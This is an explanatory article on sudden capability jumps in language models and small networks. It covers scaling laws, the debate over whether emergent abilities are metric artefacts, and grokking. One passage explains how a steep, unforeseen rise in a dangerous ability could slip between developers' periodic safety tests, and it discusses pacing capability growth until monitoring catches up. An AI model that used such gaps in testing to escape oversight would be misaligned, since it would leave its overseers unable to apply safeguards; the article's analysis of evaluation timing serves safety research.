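# Sudden capability jumps in neural networks: how they are measured, and whether slowing capability growth makes AI safer

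## What a capability jump is, and three ways one can appear

A capability jump is a rise in a neural network's measured ability that is large for the interval over which it happens. A network of one size may fail to add four-digit numbers while the next size up succeeds, or a single network may fail a test for most of its training and then quickly start to pass it. Most reported cases concern large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding agents, and researchers disagree about how many of these jumps are real. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, argues that the choice of metric or the mixture of tasks in a test partly explains many jumps, but that some reflect real transitions in the network.

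"Capability" here means a kind of task that a model can do at a stated success rate under stated test conditions. The same model can appear to have or lack a capability depending on how many attempts and which tools the test allows.

### How developers train and measure a model

A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to build a language model. Developers start with random parameters and feed the network a huge body of text, split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. An automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This stage is called pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-3,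 from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. A run of GPT-3's length with a checkpoint every 10 billion tokens would produce thirty of them.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common approximation is 6 × N × D, for N parameters and D tokens, because each token takes about two operations per parameter to pass forward through the network and about four more to calculate the corrections. For GPT-3, this gives roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Raw counts don't account for improvements in methods, so researchers use an adjusted figure called effective compute. If a new algorithm gets the same result with half the operations, a run of 10^24 FLOP using it is equivalent to 2 × 10^24 FLOP with the old method.

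Pretraining loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. Do the same for each token and average the results. Suppose the probabilities are 0.1 for "really", 0.5 for "like" and 0.25 for "chocolate". The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is their average, 1.46. In general, for n predicted tokens,

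L = −(1/n) × Σ ln P(token i, given all earlier tokens).

This quantity is also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e^L, here about 4.3, which means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to pick among 4.3 equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's log-perplexity figures and proposed log-perplexity as a standard measure for AI developers. Comparing companies this way is awkward because the figure depends on the test text and on how a model's software splits text into tokens. Dividing by bytes of text instead of tokens removes the dependence on token splitting, but the figure still depends on the test text.

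Loss falls very regularly as models grow. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to model size, data and compute. One of the best known comes from a 2022 study of more than 400 models, in which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind arrived at

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The constant 1.69 represents the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. The other two terms are the loss added by having too few parameters and too little training text. For a model with 22 billion parameters and 440 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.04. Ten times the compute (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) gives 1.94, and another tenfold increase gives about 1.86. The loss falls gradually, so it is puzzling that particular abilities sometimes jump in the same models.

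Measuring a model's abilities requires a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for instance, is a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right on the first attempt. The same model will generally score higher if a problem counts as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds.

Models go through further training stages after pretraining, and the most important one for this subject is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. In mathematics and programming, software can grade the answers, giving +1 if an answer matches the known solution and −1 if it does not. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. A model can therefore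 get much better at tasks while its loss stays the same. OpenAI's figures seem to include an example, since loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, attributes nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to later training stages and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

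### Model size, training time and calendar time

A graph of a jump shows ability on the vertical axis and one of three measures on the horizontal axis. The first is model size, with one point for each finished model. The second is training time, with one point for each checkpoint of a single model. The third is calendar time, with the best models of each month or year in order of release. McKenzie (2025) notes in the cross-disciplinary review *Emergence* that the "size" of a language model can mean its run time, the amount of training data or the number of parameters.

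A hypothetical example shows how much these graphs can differ. Suppose the task is to draw up a weekly rota for a hospital ward from a page of written constraints, and the test is 200 new rotas, with one attempt at each and no outside tools. A laboratory trains five models by the same recipe, with 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 billion parameters, and the finished models solve 1, 1, 2, 3 and 58 percent of the test. Plotted against model size, the scores jump somewhere between 30 and 100 billion parameters. But the largest model's score rises without a jump during training, with each of ten evenly spaced checkpoints solving about six percentage points more than the one before. The public would see scores go from 3 to 58 percent at once if the laboratory released only finished models, but would see a steady climb over most of a year if it released every checkpoint, one a month.

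Now suppose a rival keeps its model at 10 billion parameters and adds an RL stage in which a program checks the rotas and assigns the rewards. Six weeks later, the score has risen from 2 to 60 percent. This is a jump in calendar time with no change in model size.

Real networks can also show a jump on one kind of graph and not on another. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Catherine Olsson and colleagues on 34 transformers, the standard design for language models. After roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, every model with more than one layer abruptly became much better at using earlier text in the same passage. The gain from earlier text was then about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms) at every size. A graph of this gain over training time therefore rises sharply for any one of these models,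 while a graph of the gain against size is nearly flat for the finished multi-layer models.

On a graph of capability against model size, every point is a separate training run, and runs differ by chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) varied the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets a model's starting parameters, among other things. They found that performance rose smoothly with size for some seeds and suddenly for others. A jump between two neighbouring points may therefore appear because one run was lucky.

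Looking for jumps during a single model's training avoids comparing different models, but the step at which an ability appears is also partly random, according to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026). The paper distinguishes abrupt learning, in which the training loss suddenly drops, from grokking, in which the network changes from memorising its examples to solving new ones long after the training loss has settled. Researchers know grokking mainly from small networks.

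Capability growth over calendar time reflects the combined effects of model size, data, algorithms, reinforcement learning and business decisions about when to release. The research group Epoch AI estimates a single ability score from many benchmarks, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score on it has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. This is a change of pace, which is weaker than a jump, and the index alone can't show how much each factor contributed to it.

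### Sharpness and unpredictability

A change can be abrupt and still predictable, as when water turns to steam at a known temperature. Sharpness is a property of the curve, while unpredictability depends on what observers know and how they extrapolate. McKenzie therefore lists discontinuity among the objective characteristics of emergent phenomena and unpredictability among the subjective ones.

A steep rise can be easy to foresee if one measures the right thing. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* uses the analogy of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows smoothly with practice, but the chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A coach who records only successes and failures will be surprised by this rise, but could have foreseen it by measuring the height of each jump.

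Suppose a valid hospital rota must satisfy twenty constraints, and the model meets each one independently with probability p. The chance of a fully valid rota is then p^20. If p rises modestly, from 0.90 to 0.98, success on the whole task rises from 12 to 67 percent. Anyone tracking p could have predicted this rise. But Windows on Theory argues that for many real tasks, nobody knows how to break the work into simpler, predictable parts until some model has already done the task. So even with an exact forecast of the loss, we may not be able to predict which new tasks a model with ten times the compute will solve.

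A continuous trend can also surprise people if its slope changes. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted an unbroken line with one bend to OpenAI's log-perplexity figures for 13 models. The line fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, a little over seven weeks brought the decline that the earlier trend would have produced in a year. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend may be partly due to the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its set of test text is small, though Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that this explains the bend.

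An "emergent ability" is one that is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and not predicted by a trend fitted to the smaller ones. The term came into wide use with studies from 2022 that compared models of different sizes. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) objects that this definition depends on how the graph looks and leaves out what happens inside the network. If developers had built only large models, nobody would have seen small ones fail, and the same abilities would not have stood out. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports a stricter view from complexity science, that without evidence of an internal reorganisation that causes the new behaviour, "emergence" only describes the observer's surprise. That is a reasonable requirement for a scientific explanation, but an unexpected ability is a problem for anyone deciding when to test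 a model, whatever caused it.

Safety researchers care about jumps because developers test for dangerous abilities only at intervals, such as at certain checkpoints or before a release. Suppose the ability is breaking into a well-defended computer network without human help. If it grows slowly, a test will detect a weak version, and the developer will have time to add safeguards before the strong version arrives. If it grows fast but on a foreseeable schedule, the developer can move the test. If the rise is both steep and unforeseen, the ability can arrive between tests, and staff or customers may then be using the model under precautions meant for a weaker system. Throttling, or pacing, means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities grow without halting their growth. In Pachocki's version, each company would stay below an agreed limit, based partly on loss, until its ability to understand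 and monitor its models had reached a set milestone.

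## Benchmark scores across model sizes, and what re-scoring them shows

Much of the early evidence for capability jumps came from graphs of benchmark scores against model size or training compute. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) gave three examples in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters solved under 1 percent of three-digit additions, the 13-billion-parameter model solved 8 percent, and the 175-billion-parameter model solved 80 percent. On MMLU, a 57-subject exam with four options per question, guessing scores 25 percent. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60 percent. Google models that write short programs made very small gains over a hundredfold increase in size, then their success rate rose from 6 to 13 percent between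 68 and 138 billion parameters.

The loss of such models falls smoothly, which Ganguli and colleagues saw as compatible with sudden jumps on individual tasks. They compared the loss to a seasonal average and a single skill to the weather on one day. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model can write, so performance on it can change quickly while the average loss barely changes.

Later in 2022 a large collaboration released BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tests, including arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The collaboration tested several families of language models, each a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained by roughly the same recipe. On some tests, scores stayed flat across most sizes and then rose.

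Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases from BIG-bench and elsewhere in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, the source of the usual definition of an emergent ability. Most of their cases use few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model gets no further training. They called an ability tested this way emergent if models scored near chance up to some scale and well above chance beyond it. The table shows some of their cases, with the ratio of training compute between the two models in each row in the last column.

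| Task | Family | Last size near chance | First size clearly above | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with 2- and 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 1.9 |
| The same arithmetic | LaMDA (Google) | 29 billion | 68 billion | 5 |
| MMLU | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 43 |
| MMLU | Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | 66 |
| Word in Context | PaLM (Google) | 62 billion | 540 billion | 9 |

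The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model failed it, and its developers suspected the model's design or its training objective. They suggested training a differently built model of similar size. PaLM later succeeded without such a redesign, using about eight times GPT-3's training compute, so even GPT-3's developers had misjudged what more scale would do.

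The sizes in the table depend on the model as well as the task. Wei and colleagues point out that PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. They suggest that better training data, with more code and more languages, may be one reason. Two of them also sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand to see what kinds of task tend to be emergent, and found no clear pattern. Arithmetic is the best-known example of emergence, but a fairly low share of the arithmetic tasks were emergent.

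Wei and colleagues also suspected that the scoring was partly responsible for the jumps. For six BIG-bench tasks, they plotted LaMDA's loss on the correct answers next to the usual score. The loss improved steadily among small models whose scores were still at chance, so these models were getting better in a way the score didn't measure. But they could not use this to predict the model size at which the score would rise sharply.

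### From per-token accuracy to exact match

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that a model family's score can rise suddenly even when the models improve smoothly, because of how researchers convert the models' output into a number.

Their derivation starts from a scaling law. Suppose the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N:

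loss(N) = (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative.

Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token, that probability is

p(N) = e^(−loss(N)),

which rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Now suppose that the correct answer is L tokens long and that the benchmark uses exact match, which means that an answer scores 1 if every token is right and 0 otherwise. If errors on different tokens are independent, the expected score is

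exact match ≈ p^L.

The alternative is to count mistakes using token edit distance, the smallest number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct the model's answer. Its expected value is about L × (1 − p), so it falls linearly as p rises. For a ten-token answer, the two measures compare as follows.

| Per-token accuracy p | Exact match, p^10 | Expected wrong tokens, 10 × (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
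| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three mistakes per answer and adds 11 percentage points to the exact-match score, while going from 0.80 to 0.95 removes only 1.5 mistakes per answer and adds 49 points. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores would think the model had learned almost nothing in the first stage and a great deal in the second.

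The curve p^L has no break, however, and isn't always very steep, so Schaeffer and colleagues add small tests and a shortage of large models as further causes. At p = 0.5, a model gets about one ten-token answer in a thousand right, so it would score exactly zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten. If a model family has only one or two members in the range where the curve climbs, the graph will show a flat line and then a single high point.

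Multiple-choice tests need a separate argument because the answer is usually one letter or option rather than a long string. A model usually scores 1 on a question if it gives the correct option the highest probability, and 0 otherwise. With two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51 therefore raises the score from 0 to 1. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. In this example the squared difference only falls from 0.26 to 0.24. However, the average score over a thousand questions won't jump unless many of them switch from 0 to 1 at about the same model size.

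### The re-scored results

The paper tested this explanation in three ways. For arithmetic, Schaeffer and colleagues had the four GPT-3 models that the public could then query (350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters) multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly with size. They then generated more test questions and found that all four models had accuracy above chance, including small ones that had looked incapable. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as p^L predicts.

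Next they looked at which metrics had produced the reported jumps on BIG-bench. They used a formula from the BIG-bench team that divides the range of a model family's scores by the typical change between neighbouring sizes. At most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a separate list that Wei had annotated by hand, over 92 percent of the emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and the all-or-nothing multiple-choice grade. BIG-bench often applies several metrics to the same task, so jumps that came from the models should have appeared under more metrics. This suggests that the choice of metric produced many of the jumps, but 92 percent would be less striking if most BIG-bench results use those two metrics, so that share also needs to be known.

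LaMDA's outputs were available, so "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" could re-score them directly. When the paper used the Brier score on multiple-choice tasks where LaMDA had shown a jump, the jumps disappeared. The paper also warns that some 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families give close to 90,000 combinations, a few of which will look like jumps by chance.

Researchers also created jumps on purpose in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. In small networks trained to compress and rebuild photographs, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff rose suddenly. Similarly, networks that classify handwritten characters improved gradually on single images, but abruptly when a trial counted as correct only if the network classified every image in a set correctly. These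 experiments establish that a metric alone can produce a jump, but not that it did so in any particular language model.

The paper states that language models may well have emergent abilities and that only some of the claimed ones appear to be mirages. Schaeffer put the argument more strongly to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

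### When every step has to be right

Boaz Barak, writing on the blog Windows on Theory, accepted the mathematics but rejected the conclusion that all emergent abilities are a mirage. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require a series of correct steps, and one mistake can make the later steps wrong. For these tasks, exact match fairly measures what the user needs. A program that fails to run because of one wrong line is of little use, even if every other line is correct, and the same is true of a cyberattack with one failed step.

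Edit distance is also a flawed measure of arithmetic skill because it ignores how far an answer is from the correct number. The sum of 4,812 and 3,377 is 8,189. If each digit is a token, the answer 2,189 has an edit distance of 1 even though it is off by 6,000, while 8,190 has an edit distance of 2 even though it is off by only 1. A falling edit distance means that more digits match, but not necessarily that the model is gradually learning to add.

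So re-scoring helps with prediction but doesn't change what the models can do. It works quite well for arithmetic, because the answer divides into digits, but, as Barak points out, nobody knows the right division for many other tasks. A forecaster trying to predict when a model will first find and exploit a new software flaw has no agreed list of steps, no measurement of p for each step, and no reason to think failures on different steps are independent.

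Before the 2023 paper appeared, Wei and colleagues had made a similar check by re-scoring three BIG-bench tasks with metrics that give partial credit (BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which compare a model's text with a reference text). The jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that BLEU and ROUGE are themselves sharp. BLEU multiplies together the rates at which one-, two-, three- and four-word runs match, so an answer with no matching four-word run scores zero even if many of its single words match. In their simulations, small changes in per-token error cause large changes in both metrics. The simulations don't include BLEURT, so the check by Wei and colleagues is still some evidence that the choice of metric doesn't fully explain the jumps.

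### Thresholds that continuous metrics do not remove

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that some jumps remain under continuous metrics, so the choice of metric doesn't fully explain them. The paper plots scores against pretraining loss instead of model size, because size is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. A small model trained on more and better text can outperform a large one. For example, Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion parameters outscored GPT-3 with 175 billion on MMLU.

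"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" compares three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, each trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested about every 43 billion tokens. It also includes 28 smaller models trained on varying amounts of text. All the models used the same mixture of English and Chinese documents, the same tokenizer and nearly the same architecture. On twelve benchmarks, models with equal loss scored about the same regardless of size.

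On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K arithmetic problems. Du and colleagues think these four improved later because they are harder. The multiple-choice format can't be the reason, because RACE, a reading test with a similar format to MMLU's, improved smoothly.

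Du and colleagues then re-scored MMLU and C-Eval using two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, where lower is better. Both still showed the threshold at a loss of 2.2. The Brier score did improve while the loss was above 2.2, but it can improve without a model learning anything about the questions. A model that always puts its full probability on option A is right a quarter of the time. It scores 0 when right and 2 when wrong, for an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each of the four options a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75, half as much, though it knows no more about the questions. Du and colleagues therefore count an improvement as real only once the score drops below 0.75, which happened at the same threshold.

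Du and colleagues also used this reasoning to reinterpret the LaMDA result. They inferred from the published numbers that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each Brier score by the number of options. If so, guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks plotted, and only the largest LaMDA model would have done better than guessing. There would then still be a jump in performance despite the smooth curve. This reading is plausible but not certain, because the published numbers are the only evidence for the division.

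The threshold at a loss of 2.2 is good evidence against the view that continuous metrics always remove emergence. But scores go from no progress to steady progress at that point, which is less dramatic than the leaps in the GPT-3 graphs. Du and colleagues applied continuous metrics only to MMLU and C-Eval. They used exact match throughout for GSM8K, so the p^L explanation may still explain the threshold there. The threshold also comes from one laboratory's models. Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints, was too weak on MMLU and GSM8K to test it, and LLaMA had no public checkpoints. The value 2.2 depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens, so other developers can't use it as a warning level. Du and colleagues add that further thresholds at lower loss are possible but not guaranteed.

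### Probability on the wrong answers

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, revised part of the 2023 argument. They studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and followed each question through the steps that lead from the model's raw output to an accuracy score:

1. Take the log-probability that the model gives the correct answer, out of everything it could have written.
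2. Convert this into an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of the available options, so that the options add up to 1.
4. Score 1 if the correct option is the largest and 0 if it isn't.

At each step, they measured how closely the result correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90 percent had a correlation above 0.75 at step 1. Step 2 can't change a correlation based on rank order. The share fell to 40 percent after step 3 and dropped further after step 4. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

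Step 3 does so much damage because it makes the score depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct option in a four-option question a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the other three have 0.2 each, but wrongly if one of them has 0.6. A larger model can therefore give the correct option a higher probability and still do worse on the question. If the probability of the right answer doubles from 0.02 to 0.04 while that of a wrong answer rises from 0.01 to 0.05, the loss on the right answer improves, but the model now picks the wrong answer.

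In the 2024 data, the probabilities on correct and incorrect options both tended to rise as compute increased. For a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the incorrect ones varied by many orders of magnitude. Wei and colleagues had seen something related in LaMDA, where the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together over a range of model sizes, then separated at about the point where accuracy began to rise sharply. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because a shift in probability from one wrong option to another affects accuracy only if one of them was close to overtaking the correct answer.

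The Brier score also depends on the wrong options, and it tracked compute no better than the relative probability from step 3. So although this continuous metric made LaMDA's jumps disappear in 2023, it does not make multiple-choice results predictable. The log-probability of the correct answer scales most regularly, but it leaves out the probabilities of the wrong options, which also determine whether the model gets the question right. Du and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier work that used the perplexity of correct answers to argue that emergence was an illusion.

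Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option of every question. They don't know whether such trends would extrapolate.

### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly settled on a middle position. *Agentic Large Language Models* presents the 2022 findings and then the metric critique, which it illustrates with the GPT-3 arithmetic results. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, covers the replies to that critique in more detail. It concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, because researchers have since seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples, and inside networks during training. It leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

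The p^L argument does not apply to one of these newer results. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* tracks the probability that small Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, give to a single correct token. With one token there is no string of successes to multiply, and probability is a continuous metric. Yet on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability stays very low for much of training and then rises sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. However, this jump is over training time, not model size, and each task consists of a single prompt. The paper uses single prompts because the jump comes at slightly different times for different prompts, which also means that an average over many prompts would rise less steeply.

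*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how common irregular curves are, using 46 tasks from an earlier study in which scores were supposed to follow a simple function of the loss. Only 18 of them, or 39 percent, did so closely. The other 28 fell into five groups: scores that got worse with scale, scores that went up and down, very noisy scores, scores with no trend, and "breakthroughs" that stay flat and then rise. Only the breakthroughs resemble the jumps reported in 2022, so not all of the remaining 61 percent count as emergence. Still, the result undermines the idea that ordinary benchmark scores are predictable by default and that jumps are rare exceptions.

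Lourie and colleagues also found that small differences in set-up can change the shape of a curve. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, went up and down in one study and followed a clean trend in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer options. The text used to measure the loss matters too. On one question-answering task, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve faster than models trained on the C4 dataset when the loss was measured on C4 text, but more slowly when it was measured on program code. This is a problem for any loss threshold, including the one at 2.2. Lourie and colleagues drew their evidence from two earlier projects, which may share biases, and they acknowledge that better methods could make scaling more regular.

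*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) accepts that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity without eliminating it. It also reports a more encouraging result from 2025, that models with the same loss have about the same abilities despite differences in size, design and tokenization, as long as they share the same pretraining data. That fits what Du and colleagues found with their own models. A developer that keeps its pretraining data fixed could therefore plot all its models on one curve of ability against loss, though the curve could still bend.

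A more philosophical objection is that the metric has no bearing on whether an ability is emergent. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* argues that a network is a complex nonlinear system whose abilities come from interactions among many simple units and can't be derived from the behaviour of any one of them, so they are emergent whether the score rises smoothly or suddenly. That may be a correct use of the word, but it makes nearly every ability of a large network emergent and doesn't help predict which ones will appear abruptly.

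### Few sizes and one run per size

Both sides of the original dispute worked with very few models: eight sizes of GPT-3, thirteen of LaMDA, four each of Gopher and Chinchilla, and three of PaLM. Gopher's MMLU score rose somewhere within a 43-fold increase in compute, with no model in between, so re-scoring the existing outputs cannot show whether the rise was gradual or sudden. The smooth curves have the same limitation. Schaeffer and colleagues had four GPT-3 models, the two largest of which differ 26-fold in size. Four points can fit a smooth curve even if performance jumps inside that gap, including when it is measured by token edit distance. The four did not include the 13-billion-parameter model, which was the first to show some skill at three-digit addition.

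The models in a family also differ in more than size. LaMDA's arithmetic score rose sharply between the models with 29 and 68 billion parameters, but the larger model had trained on 292 billion tokens and the smaller one on 132 billion. The published scores don't show how much of the gain came from the extra parameters and how much from the extra text. Comparisons across families are even harder because developers use different data and designs. Wei and colleagues judged that testing every difference between PaLM and earlier models would cost too much.

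Each point on a graph of benchmark scores against model size usually comes from one training run, so the random seed affects the shape of the curve. Zhao and colleagues found that on some tasks, scores from different seeds cluster into a high group and a low group. No choice of metric corrects for this; it requires training many models at many closely spaced sizes, which is affordable only for small models. Du and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model alone took 20 days to train on 2,048 graphics processors.

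## Controlled experiments on small networks

A small network trains in minutes or hours, so researchers can repeat an experiment hundreds of times. Some are also simple enough that researchers can, given time, work out how they reach their answers. Experiments on small networks can test whether something inside a network changes gradually before its score jumps, and how much the jump depends on chance.

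### Grokking

The best-known sudden change in a small network is grokking. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of mathematical operations, such as division modulo 97. Modular arithmetic works like a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2 because counting starts again after 12. The division table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, because there are 97 numbers modulo 97 and none can be divided by zero. The network was trained on half of the entries and tested on the other half. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 12 comes after 11.

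The network got nearly all of its training equations right within 1,000 training steps. On equations it had not seen, its accuracy barely improved until about 100,000 steps and approached 100 percent only after nearly a million. For most of that time, anyone testing the network would have concluded that it had only memorised its examples.

The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. On the table for combining rearrangements of five objects, with 25 to 30 percent of the entries in the training set, each 1 percent cut in training data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 percent. With much more data, accuracy on seen and unseen equations rose roughly together. On some tables, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalised within the time allowed, even with 95 percent of the entries in the training set.

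Power and colleagues also tested weight decay, a common technique that steadily shrinks a network's parameters towards zero during training. They found that it more than halved the data needed to generalise, compared with most of the other techniques they tried. They switched it off for the million-step run to show how late generalisation can begin.

### What a grokked network computes

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer, with weight decay, to add modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon fitted the training pairs, and it generalised after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). It had learned to add by rotating around a circle:

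1. Turn each number into a position on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network represents by its sine and cosine.
2. Combine the positions of a and b into the position of a + b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. A full turn leads back to the start, so sums above 112 wrap around automatically.
3. For each possible answer c, calculate cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). This is 1, its highest value, when c is correct.
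4. Add up the results for several frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

The network needs several frequencies because a single one barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total across the two frequencies is about 0.01, compared with 2 for the correct answer. The main network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

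Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the computation. When they kept only the five frequencies in the network's output, its loss fell by 70 percent, so the rest of the output had slightly hurt its performance. When they deleted the ten directions in the last hidden layer that carry these frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers. Four more networks with different random seeds learned the same method with other frequencies.

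Because they knew the algorithm, they could define two progress measures, quantities inside the network that change gradually before the test score jumps. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies are kept, so it falls as the circuit (the part of the network that carries out the algorithm) improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples with those frequencies removed. It is low while the network can fit the examples by memorisation alone, and rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit. The two measures divide the main run into three phases.

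| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | still high | starts to fall | rises |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The circuit thus formed over about 8,000 epochs in which the test score hardly changed. During that time, the memorising parts of the network still interfered with its answers to unseen questions. The score jumped when weight decay removed those parts.

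Another experiment in the paper shows that a network can learn abruptly without the delay seen in grokking. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on five-digit addition with new random examples at every step, so that it could not rely on memorising them. Training and test loss fell together, in several abrupt drops, as the network learned different digits of the answer. When the researchers limited training to 700 examples, the delay came back, so the limited training set causes it.

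### Why generalising replaces memorising

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer an explanation based on the cost of large parameters. Training with weight decay minimises

total loss = prediction loss + α × ½ × (parameter norm)²,

where the parameter norm is the square root of the sum of all squared parameters and α sets the strength of the decay. More confident correct answers reduce the first term but usually need larger parameters, which increase the second. A circuit is efficient if it gives confident answers with a small norm. Suppose the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. Memorisation then comes first, and further training reduces the total loss by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one.

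Which circuit is more efficient depends on the size of the training set. A memorising circuit has to store every additional example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while a generalising circuit handles new examples without any change. There should be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. A network trained on more data than this should eventually generalise, and one trained on less should end up memorising.

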